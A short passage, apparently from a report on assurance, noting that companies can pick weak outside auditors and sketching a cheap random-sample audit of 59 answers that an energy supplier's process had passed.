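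Stelling and colleagues point out that a company could promise outside audits and then choose auditors who lack the expertise or independence to give real assurance.

The energy supplier can arrange an inexpensive outside check. Each quarter, an independent complaints adviser could read 59 answers chosen at random from those the supplier's own process had passed. At two minutes an answer, this would take about two hours. If the adviser found no mistakes, the supplier could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of its passed answers were wrong. The adviser should draw the sample, because the supplier could leave out doubtful answers.
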